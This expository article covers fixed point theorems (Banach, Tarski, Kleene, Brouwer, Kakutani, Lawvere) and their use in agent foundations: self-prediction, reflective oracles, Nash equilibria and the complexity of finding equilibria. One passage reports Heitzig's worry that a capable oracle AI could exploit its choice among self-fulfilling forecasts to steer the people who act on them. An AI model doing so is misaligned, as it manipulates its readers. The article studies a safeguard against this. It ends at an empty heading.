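# Fixed point theorems and their role in agent foundations research

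## What a fixed point is and why self-predicting agents need one

A fixed point of a function f from a set to itself is an input x that the function returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Among the real numbers, squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, while adding 1 has none. The cosine function has one, near 0.739, which anyone can find by repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians. A fixed point theorem states conditions under which a function must have a fixed point, and some of these theorems also give a method for finding it. Economists use them to show that markets have equilibrium prices, and game theorists use them to show that games have equilibria.

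Fixed points also appear throughout agent foundations, which seeks exact mathematical models of agents that reason and decide inside the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the field with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and her own decision is one more fact about it. The usual mathematical description of an agent is a policy, a function from what the agent observes to the action it takes, or to the probabilities of its actions. That description suits Alexei well, since the game stays the same whatever he thinks about it. But Emmy's world contains her policy, and may contain other systems that predict it.

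In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the field's methods as almost exclusively mathematical and says he can hardly think how an experiment would bear on his work. A commenter replied that experiments are what connect a framework to reality, and that most elegant mathematics never finds a use. Fixed point theorems settle the narrower, prior question of whether a consistent model of a given kind of agent can exist.

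### Self-prediction as an equation

Suppose a program reads a prediction of its own output and then outputs 0 or 1. Let f(x) be its output after reading the prediction x. The prediction is correct exactly when f(x) = x, which is what it means for x to be a fixed point of f. So a correct prediction is a fixed point however the predictor arrived at it.

Now suppose the program does the opposite of whatever prediction it reads. Then f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so f has no fixed point on the set {0, 1}. More computing power or a perfect copy of the program's source code would not help the predictor, because whichever value it announces, the program outputs the other. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with the same structure, in which someone must draw an accurate map of a road still under construction while the builders look at the map and build the road differently. No map can be accurate, because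 each one leads to a road that doesn't match it.

A correct prediction becomes possible if the predictor can announce a probability instead of a single bit. Suppose it announces a probability p that the output will be 1, and the program draws a random bit that equals 1 with probability p, then outputs the opposite bit. The program outputs 1 with probability f(p) = 1 − p, so the prediction is correct when p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. This solution exists even though the program still reverses the bit it draws.

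Rock-paper-scissors works the same way with three answers. Suppose Ann expects Bob to play some move and plays the move that beats it, while Bob foresees this and plays the move that beats hers. If Ann expects rock, she plays paper and Bob plays scissors, so her expectation was wrong. The other two expectations fail in the same way, because two steps round a cycle of three never lead back to the start. There is a fixed point if we use probabilities instead of single moves. Assigning 1/3 to each move is unchanged by shifting the moves round the cycle, and it is also the strategy game theory prescribes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that once one player plays this way, the other loses nothing by doing the same.

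Allowing the prediction to be a probability does not guarantee that a correct one exists. Suppose that the program reads the number p exactly, outputs 1 if p is below 1/2, and outputs 0 otherwise. Announcing 1/2 or more makes the output certain to be 0, and announcing anything less makes it certain to be 1, so again no announcement is correct. This rule jumps at 1/2, whereas 1 − p changes continuously with p. A correct announcement exists if the program sees p only through random draws, as above, or if it can randomise in any proportion when p is exactly 1/2.

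Negation swaps true and false, so it has no fixed point on those two answers. A system that can refer to itself can usually build a sentence or a program that applies negation. If answers must be definite, either some questions go unanswered or the system cannot express them. A consistent set of answers does exist when answers can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and depend continuously on one another. Much of the work lies in ensuring that continuity and in deciding whether an answer like "1/2" is useful.

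### Three families, and the one that works by repetition

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant published a sequence of posts called *Fixed Points*, and in its summary, *Fixed Point Discussion*, he sorted the theorems into three families. (He set aside a fourth, from number theory, as not relevant to AI.)

Topological theorems, such as Brouwer's and Kakutani's, use continuity and the shape of the space to prove that a fixed point exists. For example, a continuous curve that starts above the line y = x and ends below it must cross the line, and any crossing is a fixed point. This argument can't be used to locate a crossing or to choose among several. Diagonal theorems, of which Lawvere's is the most general, apply a function to its own code. Given f, define g(x) = f(x(x)), where x(x) means running x on its own code. Then g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. Iterative theorems find a fixed point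 by applying the function repeatedly.

A function f is a contraction if there is a number q < 1 such that, for any two points x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most q times the distance between x and y. Stefan Banach's theorem of 1922 guarantees that every contraction on a complete metric space (one with a notion of distance and no missing limit points) has exactly one fixed point, and that applying f repeatedly from any starting point leads to it. Each step of the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), … is at most q times as long as the step before, so the total remaining distance shrinks towards zero and the sequence converges to a limit, which f must leave in place. There cannot be two fixed points, because f would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

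For a numerical case, suppose that publishing a forecast p of some event changes the event's probability to f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. Here q = 0.5. Starting from the forecast 0, one gets

0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, 0.525, 0.5375, …

and the sequence closes in on 8/15, about 0.5333, from alternate sides. The error halves at every step. The swap p → 1 − p escapes the theorem by a hair, since it preserves distances exactly (q = 1). Starting from 0.3 it gives 0.7, then 0.3 again, and so on for ever, although the fixed point 1/2 is there. Nor does it suffice that distances always shrink by some amount. One of Garrabrant's exercises asks for a counterexample, and x → x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards will do: it brings any two points closer together, and yet it moves every point to the right.

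The theorem applies, for example, to gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeatedly taking small steps downhill. Gradient descent is a contraction when the function curves upwards strongly enough everywhere, its curvature is bounded and the steps are small enough. The fixed point is then the function's minimum, and the method converges to it exponentially fast.

Alfred Tarski's theorem, also called the Knaster–Tarski theorem, uses order instead of distance. It applies to a complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Examples include the interval [0, 1] and the set of all subsets of a given set, ordered by inclusion. If a function f from the lattice to itself preserves the order, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then f has a least fixed point. To prove this, let u be the greatest lower bound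 of all x with f(x) ≤ x. For each such x we have u ≤ x, hence f(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ x. So f(u) is also a lower bound, which gives f(u) ≤ u. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(u)) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is itself one of these x, and u ≤ f(u). Therefore f(u) = u. Every fixed point is also one of these x, so u is the least fixed point.

This does not require f to be continuous. It can have any number of jumps, provided they are all upward. Of the four functions from {0, 1} to itself, three preserve the order and have fixed points. The fourth swaps 0 and 1, which reverses the order and leaves no fixed point.

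Stephen Kleene's theorem gives a condition under which applying f repeatedly, starting from the least element ⊥, leads to the least fixed point. If f also preserves the limits of increasing sequences, the least fixed point is the limit of ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), and so on. Without that condition, the sequence can stop short. For example, let f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 for x below 1/2, and f(x) = 1 from 1/2 upwards. Starting at 0, the sequence continues 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, and so on, with limit 1/2. But f(1/2) = 1, so f must be applied again after infinitely many steps to reach the only fixed point, 1. In general, reaching the least fixed point guaranteed by Tarski's theorem may take many such restarts.

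Kleene's theorem works on any ordered set with a least element and limits for increasing sequences, even if the set is not a full lattice. This is why computer scientists can use it to give a meaning to programs that call themselves. The theorem also applies to the swap of 0 and 1 if we add a third value ⊥, meaning "no output", and place it below both. Consider a program that simulates itself and reverses the result. If the simulation never finishes, the program has nothing to reverse and never finishes either, so the extended swap sends ⊥ to ⊥. This swap preserves the order and its least fixed point is ⊥, which means the program runs forever. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same outcome for two agents that each try to simulate the other to see what it will do.

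*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) shows how a least fixed point can help when an AI system only answers questions but its readers act on the answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the reply. Announcing a probability of 0.1 makes 0.1 correct, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. The question doesn't determine which of these numbers the system should give, but the choice affects the founder's prospects. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit that freedom.

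He therefore has the system report a set C of probabilities. Let F(C) contain every probability that would result if the readers adopted some subset of C and acted on it. A larger set has more subsets, so F preserves inclusion however the readers behave, and Tarski's theorem gives a least C with F(C) = C. Call the probability if the system declines to answer the baseline. Suppose that only intervals count as answers, that the reaction to a single number rises continuously with it, and that the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to its members. The report is then the interval between the baseline and the limit reached by applying the single-number reaction repeatedly, starting from the baseline. With Heitzig's curve for the founder and a baseline of 0.4, the iterates are roughly 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and so on, approaching 0.1, so the report is the interval from 0.1 to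 0.4.

The system no longer has a choice to make, but its designers still have to choose a rule. The values 0.8 and 0.9 are as self-consistent as 0.1 and are excluded only because the baseline lies on the wrong side of 0.8. Heitzig offers a variant whose answer must include all three values, which widens it to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. He leaves open which rule is better.

### Garrabrant's advice, and which theorem served which result

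In *Fixed Point Exercises*, the opening post of the sequence, Garrabrant (2018) gives two answers to people who ask him what mathematics to study to get into agent foundations. The first is to take the introductory course in every subfield, since he found later courses much less helpful. The second is to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. He considers the two answers very similar because the theorems are spread across mathematics. He counts Lawvere's as algebra, Banach's as analysis, Brouwer's as topology, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem as logic, and Sperner's lemma as combinatorics. The sequence offers about thirty exercises in three sets, one for each family, followed by the summary and four research posts.

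The researcher presents this only as a view of his own habits, and he also says that the exercises have no direct connection to AI safety. Interest in fixed points may have continued after the sequence. The call for a 2025 conference on the field, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, lists "Reflective stability and fixed points in agency" as one of seventeen possible topics.

Earlier results provide better support. *Fixed Point Discussion* lists those from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey.

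| Theorem or method | Family | MIRI result |
|---|---|---|
| Kakutani | topological | probabilistic truth predicates: probabilities for sentences that may mention those same probabilities |
| Kakutani | topological | reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can call the same oracle |
| Brouwer | topological | logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them |
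| Löb | diagonal | the obstacle that an agent meets when it tries to prove its own reasoning trustworthy |
| Löb | diagonal | cooperation between programs that read each other's source code |
| self-application | diagonal | quines, programs that can obtain and use their own source code |

The iterative family has no entry, and the swap suggests why. A model of self-prediction has to handle programs that do the opposite of what they read. On the answers 0 and 1, or on the probabilities between them, such a program neither contracts distances nor preserves order. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems require neither property, but Garrabrant acknowledges that the equilibria they guarantee need not be unique, are hard to compute, and can feel arbitrary.

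## The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem of 1912 guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set in n-dimensional space to itself. In finite dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded, and a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Intervals, solid discs and solid cubes all qualify. So does the set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes, which is why the theorem suits questions about prediction. With three outcomes, the distributions (x₁, x₂, x₃) form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one outcome.

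In one dimension, the proof is the earlier argument that the curve must cross the line y = x. For a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself, let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. By the intermediate value theorem, g(x) = 0 for some x, so f(x) = x.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to the plane, where the displacement f(x) − x is an arrow that can turn to the opposite direction without shrinking to zero. The proof has to use the whole boundary at once.

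### Sperner's lemma

Emanuel Sperner's 1928 doctoral dissertation supplied a way to prove Brouwer's theorem by counting. *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Shapiro, 2015) gives the proof for a triangle, and the proof of the general case follows the same plan.

Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle cut into triangular cells, any two of which share a whole edge, a single vertex or nothing. The corners of the large triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3. Each vertex on a side has one of the two labels at the ends of that side, and each interior vertex has any of the three labels. The lemma states that an odd number of cells have all three labels at their corners, so there is at least one such cell.

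To prove it, we call an edge a door if its ends are labelled 1 and 2. A cell with all three labels has one door, a cell labelled 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other cell has none. The sum of these counts over all cells is therefore odd exactly when the number of fully labelled cells is odd. We can also find this sum edge by edge. A door inside the large triangle belongs to two cells, so it adds 2. A door on the boundary adds 1, and all such doors lie on the side between corners 1 and 2, since each of the other sides lacks one of those labels. Along that side the labels start at 1 and end at 2, so they switch an odd number of times. The sum is therefore odd, which proves the lemma.

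In the triangle of distributions (x₁, x₂, x₃), we label each vertex p with the number of a coordinate that f lowers, that is, an i with fᵢ(p) < pᵢ. Such a coordinate exists unless p is a fixed point, because the coordinates of p and f(p) both sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. The corner (1, 0, 0) gets the label 1, since its other coordinates are 0 and cannot fall. On the side between corners 1 and 2, the third coordinate is 0, so the label 3 cannot occur there. The other corners and sides work the same way, so the labels obey Sperner's rules.

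Every subdivision therefore has a cell with one vertex where f lowers the first coordinate, one where it lowers the second and one where it lowers the third. Because the triangle is compact, a sequence of such cells whose diameters shrink to zero has a subsequence that converges to a single point x. By continuity, f₁(x) ≤ x₁, f₂(x) ≤ x₂ and f₃(x) ≤ x₃. The coordinates of f(x) and those of x both sum to 1, so none of these inequalities can be strict, and f(x) = x.

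In n dimensions the proof uses n + 1 labels and works by induction, using the lemma for n − 1 dimensions to count the doors on the boundary. To extend the result from a simplex (the n-dimensional version of a triangle) to another compact convex set K, we place K inside a large simplex and let r send each point to the nearest point of K. The map r is continuous because K is closed and convex. The function f(r(x)) maps the simplex into K, so it has a fixed point x, which must lie in K. Hence r(x) = x, so f(x) = x.

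### Why each hypothesis is needed

A circle is closed and bounded but not convex, and a quarter turn is a continuous function from the circle to itself that moves every point. (A quarter turn of the solid disc leaves the centre in place.) A set doesn't have to be convex for the conclusion to hold, though. If we bend a disc into a crescent, every continuous function from the crescent to itself still has a fixed point, because undoing the bend turns each such function into a continuous function from the disc to itself. Szymik (2013) notes in *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* that bending a set in this way preserves the property, and that spheres of every dimension, like the circle, have continuous functions to themselves with no fixed point.

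Brouwer's theorem requires the set to be closed. The function x/2 maps the interval (0, 1] into itself but has no fixed point there, because the only solution of x/2 = x is 0, which is not in the interval. The set must also be bounded, since x + 1 maps the closed half-line [0, ∞) into itself and has no fixed point.

The program from the previous section, which outputs 1 if the announced probability p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, shows why Brouwer's theorem requires continuity. The probability that it outputs 1 is a step function of p that jumps over the line y = x at 1/2, so it has no fixed point. Kakutani's theorem generalizes the remedy mentioned in that section, which was to allow any proportion of 0s and 1s when p is exactly 1/2.

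### Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, replaced the function by a set-valued map, which assigns to each point x of K a set F(x) of points of K. A fixed point of F is an x that belongs to F(x). Let K again be a nonempty compact convex set in n-dimensional space. The theorem states that F has a fixed point if it meets two conditions:

- Every F(x) is nonempty and convex.
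- F has a closed graph: if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in F(xₙ) converge to y, then y is in F(x).

The repaired step function has F(p) = {1} for p below 1/2, F(p) = {0} for p above 1/2, and F(1/2) = [0, 1]. It meets both conditions, and its fixed point is 1/2. Changing F(1/2) so that either condition fails can remove the fixed point, as happens with {0, 1} and with {0}. With F(1/2) = {0, 1}, the graph is still closed, but the value at 1/2 is not convex. With F(1/2) = {0}, every value is convex, but the graph is not closed because it lacks the limit point (1/2, 1).

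Kakutani derived the theorem from Brouwer's by approximation. Divide a triangle into small cells, choose any point of F(v) at each vertex v, and fill in the values inside each cell by linear interpolation. This gives an ordinary continuous function, which has a fixed point x by Brouwer's theorem. Suppose x lies in a cell with vertices v₁, v₂, v₃ and chosen values y₁, y₂, y₃. Then x is a weighted average of the vertices, and because x is fixed, it is also the same weighted average of the values:

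x = λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃.

As the cells shrink, we can choose a subsequence along which x, the weights and the values yᵢ all converge. The three vertices converge to the same limit x* as x. Because F has a closed graph, the limit of each yᵢ lies in F(x*). Since F(x*) is convex, it also contains the weighted average of these limits, which is x*. The same proof works in n dimensions, and the nearest-point trick extends it from simplices to all compact convex sets.

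Garrabrant also thinks of such maps as limits of ordinary continuous functions, but he takes the limit in a different place. Consider a program that outputs 1 if the announced probability p is below 1/3 and 0 if it is above. For a large number n, replace the jump by a steep ramp, so that the output probability falls linearly from 1 to 0 as p goes from 1/3 − 1/n to 1/3 + 1/n. Solving for the fixed point gives

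p = 1/3 + 1/(3(n + 2)).

As n grows, the graph of the ramp approaches the graph of the set-valued map, and p approaches 1/3. The distance here is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either graph lies from the other. Garrabrant proves that every map meeting Kakutani's conditions is a limit of continuous functions in this sense, and that every closed-graph limit of this kind has a fixed point. In two or more dimensions, his result covers more maps than Kakutani's. For example, the map that assigns the entire unit circle to every point of a square is a limit of continuous functions, although a circle isn't convex.

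Garrabrant then suggests keeping the whole sequence instead of passing to the limit. The hyperreal numbers extend the reals with infinitesimals, which are nonzero but smaller in size than every positive real. An infinite sequence of reals represents each hyperreal, and two sequences represent the same one if they agree at "most" positions, where an ultrafilter defines "most". A sequence of continuous functions then gives a single function on the hyperreals, and the sequence of their fixed points represents a fixed point of that function. In the example, the fixed point lies an infinitesimal distance above 1/3, about a third of the way from the middle of the ramp to its foot, and that position determines the output probability. The program therefore responds to a difference too small for real numbers to express, instead of randomising in an arbitrary proportion at one exact value. Rounding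 the fixed point to the nearest real recovers Kakutani's. Garrabrant offers this as an intuition for reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates, but admits that the connection is vague.

### Infinitely many dimensions

Describing an agent that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language takes infinitely many numbers. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends Kakutani's theorem to such infinite-dimensional cases, and Ky Fan published the same extension that year. The conditions on F are unchanged, but K is now a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. This is a vector space with a notion of closeness under which addition and scaling are continuous, distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, and every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point.

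Compactness now has its general meaning, that whenever a family of open sets covers K, finitely many of them cover it. Being closed and bounded no longer suffices. For example, take the continuous functions v from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1, and measure the distance between two of them by their greatest difference. They form a closed, bounded, convex set, and sending v(t) to t·v(t) maps this set continuously into itself. A fixed point would have to be 0 for all t below 1 and 1 at t = 1, so it could not be continuous. By contrast, the set of all infinite lists of numbers in [0, 1] is compact if convergence means convergence in each position separately, so the theorem applies to lists of probabilities.

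Glicksberg's proof reduces the problem to finitely many dimensions. Given a small closed convex neighbourhood V of zero, compactness lets us choose finitely many points of K so that every point of K is within V of at least one of them. The weighted averages of the chosen points form a finite-dimensional set K_V, and each F(x) meets K_V once it is enlarged by V. Kakutani's theorem, applied to the enlarged map on K_V, then gives a point x that is within V of F(x). As V shrinks, these points accumulate at some point of K, which is an exact fixed point because F has a closed graph.

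### Matching pennies and Nash's proof

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Ann if they differ. Let p be the probability that Ann shows heads and q the probability that Bob does. Heads gives Ann an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails gives her 1 − 2q. Bob averages 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. The best responses are therefore:

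| If the other player's probability of heads is | Ann's best values of p | Bob's best values of q |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | {0} | {1} |
| exactly 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| above 1/2 | {1} | {0} |

These sets, written A(q) and B(p), define a set-valued map on the square that sends (p, q) to all pairs whose first entry is in A(q) and whose second is in B(p). At a fixed point, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. If q were above 1/2, then p would be 1, and so q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, then p would be 0, and so q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q = 1/2. Then p must also be 1/2, because p above 1/2 would force q = 0 and p below 1/2 would force q = 1. The pair (1/2, 1/2) satisfies both conditions, so it is the only fixed point.

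At this point neither player has a reason to prefer 1/2. When Bob chooses 1/2, every strategy earns Ann an average of 0, so she could show heads every time and do equally well, as long as Bob didn't change his strategy. The two strategies are best responses to each other only when both players choose 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved in about a page that every game with finitely many players and options has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. He assigned to each combination of strategies the set of combinations that are best responses to it. These sets are convex because a player's average payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so any mixture of best responses is also a best response. The graph of this assignment is closed because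 payoffs vary continuously. Kakutani's theorem then gives a combination that is a best response to itself, which is a Nash equilibrium. Nash credited David Gale with suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem.

A year later, Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) gave a second proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. Nash defines a player's gain from an option as the amount by which switching to it would raise the player's average payoff, or 0 if it would not. He adds each gain to the probability of its option, then divides each player's results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This transformation is continuous. If Ann shows heads half the time and Bob three quarters of the time, Ann's gain from heads is 1/2 and her gain from tails is 0, so her probability of heads moves from 1/2 to (1/2 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Bob has nothing to gain and stays at 3/4. At a fixed point of the transformation,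 all gains are 0. To see why, note that at least one option a player uses pays no more than that player's average, so its gain is 0. If any of the player's other gains were positive, the division would reduce this option's probability, and the point would not be fixed.

### Choosing and finding a fixed point

In two-player zero-sum games it doesn't matter which equilibrium the players reach, because every equilibrium gives the same average payoffs. In other games it can matter. Nash gives an example in which both players receive 1 if both pick their first option, and 0 otherwise. Both picking the first option is an equilibrium, but so is both picking the second, because neither player can gain by switching alone. In another of his examples, the players receive 1 each if they pick corresponding options and lose 10 each if they don't. They coordinate perfectly in two of the equilibria, but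 in a third they both toss a fair coin and lose 4.5 each on average. The existence proof doesn't distinguish between good and bad equilibria. For another game with several equilibria, Nash noted only that players in empirical tests tended towards one of them.

Sperner's lemma provides a way to search for a fixed point. Shapiro describes it as a walk through a house whose rooms are the cells. A fully labelled room has one door, and every other room has two doors or none. Someone who enters from outside and never uses a door twice ends either in a fully labelled room or outside again. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outer doors, and the number of outer doors is odd, so some entrance leads to a fully labelled room. Its vertices are nearly fixed points if the cells are small. However, the walk may pass through a great many rooms, because halving the width of the cells in n dimensions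 multiplies their number by 2ⁿ.

Computer scientists put problems of this kind in a class called PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". A problem in PPAD consists of a network of one-way links, usually too large to write out, and a short program that computes the links at any given node. It also includes one known unbalanced node, which has different numbers of links going in and out. The task is to find another unbalanced node, which must exist because every link leaves one node and enters one, so the imbalances cancel overall.

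The walk through the house fits this description if the walker may go through a door only with the label 1 on the left. A room with two doors then has one way in and one way out, so the only unbalanced rooms are the fully labelled ones. The outside is the unbalanced node known from the start, because the labels along the outer side switch from 1 to 2 one more time than they switch back.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. When Papadimitriou introduced the class, he proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a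 Nash Equilibrium*, proved the same for approximate Nash equilibria of three-player games, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. The more familiar NP-completeness suits these problems poorly because it relies on the possibility that no solution exists, and these problems always have one.

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues reverses Nash's argument. Given a function on a cube, they construct a game in which three players' probabilities are the coordinates of a point. Additional players serve as components of a circuit, and their payoffs lead the first three to adjust their probabilities the way the function moves the point. The game's equilibria correspond to fixed points of the function. One component compares two probabilities and outputs 0 or 1 depending on which is larger. When they are equal, it may output any value in between, and no design can avoid this. Kakutani's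 theorem requires the same freedom at a jump. The construction also explains why Nash needed a theorem as strong as Brouwer's. Farina (2024) remarks in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that nobody knows an existence proof that does without it.

These results do not prove that equilibria are hard to find, because there could still be a fast algorithm for PPAD. However, any algorithm that tries to find a fixed point of a Brouwer function only by evaluating the function at chosen points needs exponential time in the worst case. Many particular games are easy to solve. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm appears efficient in practice for two-player games in general. Daskalakis and colleagues nevertheless think the result weakens equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour: "if your laptop can't find it, then,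 probably, neither can the market." That objection is weaker when a fixed point theorem is used only to show that the definition of an agent is consistent.

Even with unlimited computing power, no rule can choose a fixed point of every continuous function on [0, 1] in such a way that the choice varies continuously with the function. Szymik gives a family of functions that shows this. Rescaled to [0, 1], it can describe a forecast x that changes the probability of the event it concerns. For each t between 0 and 1, the new probability is

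fₜ(x) = x + (1 − 2t)/3,

except that values below 1/3 become 1/3 and values above 2/3 become 2/3. When t is below 1/2, the event always becomes a little more likely than announced until it reaches the upper limit, so the only correct forecast is 2/3. When t is above 1/2, the only correct forecast is 1/3. At t = 1/2 every forecast from 1/3 to 2/3 is correct. The functions change smoothly with t, but any rule that selects a correct forecast must jump from 2/3 to 1/3 as t passes 1/2. Szymik shows that the same problem arises on every convex set with more than one point in a Banach space, a class that includes all the finite-dimensional spaces above.

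In this family, a forecaster who tolerates small errors can avoid the jump. Near t = 1/2 every forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 is almost correct, so the announcement can slide quickly from one end to the other. In general, tolerating small errors isn't enough to avoid a jump. Suppose a reaction curve with three fixed points, like the one in Heitzig's example of the founder and her investors, is part of a family in which the whole curve rises gradually. At the start only a low forecast is correct, and at the end only a high one is. On the way, the low fixed point meets the middle one and both disappear. A forecaster who has been announcing the low value must then move to the high one, and the forecasts in between are not even approximately correct.

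## Lawvere's theorem, self-referring programs and Löb's theorem

Unlike the proofs of Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems, a diagonal construction does not require continuity and gives an explicit formula for the fixed point. Georg Cantor used one to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, and Russell, Gödel and Tarski later used similar ones in logic. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, Lawvere (1969) proposed a single theorem to cover all four arguments. He stated it in terms of category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, but its proof needs only sets and functions.

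### Lawvere's theorem for sets

Let A and B be sets, and let φ assign to each element a of A a function φ(a) from A to B. Suppose every function from A to B is φ(a) for some a. Then every function from B to B has a fixed point.

To prove this, define g(a) = f(φ(a)(a)) for every a in A. Since g is a function from A to B, there is some p with φ(p) = g. Applying both functions to p gives

φ(p)(p) = g(p) = f(φ(p)(p)),

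so φ(p)(p) is a fixed point of f.

We can picture φ as a table in which row a lists the values of φ(a). The function g runs down the diagonal and applies f to each entry. If g is itself row p, it meets the diagonal in column p, and the entry there must equal f of itself. If f has no fixed point, g cannot be any of the rows. In the following table, A is {0, 1, 2}, B is {0, 1}, and f swaps 0 and 1:

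| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ(0) | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| φ(1) | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| φ(2) | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The function g differs from φ(0) in column 0, from φ(1) in column 1 and from φ(2) in column 2. A larger table would also have a missing row, which we could construct from its longer diagonal in the same way.

Cantor's theorem follows. A function from A to {0, 1} defines a subset of A, so φ assigns a subset to each element of A. The elements that do not belong to their own assigned subset form a subset that φ assigns to no element. In the table, that subset is {1}. Every set, finite or infinite, therefore has more subsets than elements.

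If B has two or more elements, some function from B to itself has no fixed point, such as one that sends an element b₀ to a different element b₁ and everything else to b₀. As Higuchi (2026) notes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, the theorem's hypothesis therefore holds for sets only when A is nonempty and B has exactly one element. For sets, the theorem is useful only in its contrapositive form, as a proof that some function from A to B is missing from a family indexed by A.

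*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) restates Lawvere's results for sets and shows that g can follow any path through the table, not only the diagonal, as long as it changes at least one entry in every row. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in these arguments but does not answer the question.

### The version for cartesian closed categories

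The theorem can produce interesting fixed points if we allow only certain functions, such as continuous or computable ones. The table then only needs to contain the allowed functions, and f must be allowed too.

Lawvere works in a cartesian closed category, which consists of objects and the permitted maps between them. Any two objects A and B have a product A × B, which plays the role of the set of pairs, and an object Bᴬ, which plays the role of the set of maps from A to B. An evaluation map takes a map and an input to the corresponding output. There is also an object 1 that behaves like a set with one element, and a point of A is a map from 1 to A.

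A map φ from A to Bᴬ is point-surjective if every point of Bᴬ is φ(p) for some point p of A. Lawvere's theorem states that if such a φ exists, every map f from B to B has a fixed point. The proof is the same as before. The function g copies a into the pair (a, a), applies φ to the first copy, evaluates the result at the second and then applies f. Each step is a permitted map, so g is one too, and therefore g is φ(p) for some point p of A.

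The theorem can fail if φ only comes arbitrarily close to every map. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an article in a wiki on category theory, gives a counterexample in which A is the natural numbers and B is a circle. A map from A to B is an infinite sequence of points on the circle, and φ is a countable list of these sequences. Some lists approximate every sequence as closely as we like in any finite number of positions, but a rotation of the circle can move every point and so have no fixed point.

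Higuchi describes an example in which the hypothesis holds and B has more than one element. Let A and B both be the collection of all sets of natural numbers. In a permitted map, every number in the output depends only on the presence of finitely many numbers in the input. We can describe such a map with a list of instructions of the form "once the input contains these numbers, output n". If we number the possible instructions, the list becomes a set of natural numbers, so the collection contains a description of every permitted map from the collection to itself. In Higuchi's numbering, 14 stands for "always output 4" and 98 for "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore turns {1, 2} into {4, 7}, and turns itself into {4}.

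Lawvere's theorem implies that every permitted map on this collection has a fixed point. The map that sends each set to its complement has no fixed point, but it isn't permitted, because adding a number to the input removes that number from the output. Researchers in agent foundations have asked whether a space of agents could similarly contain every continuous policy.

The proof uses less than the theorem assumes. Yanofsky remarks that φ needs to reach only functions built in the same way as g. Roberts (2023), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, goes further, observing that the proof forms the pair (a, a) but never has to extract an element from a pair. His example allows only functions between countably infinite sets that take each value finitely often. Infinitely many pairs share a first element, so the function that extracts it is not allowed, and Lawvere's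 version does not apply. But if F(a, b) is an allowed function whose values are natural numbers, then F(a, a) + 1 is also allowed, and it differs from every row of F. The argument still has to copy a, which serves as both the row and the column, so it fails in linear logic, which does not in general let us use an assumption twice.

### Programs that never halt

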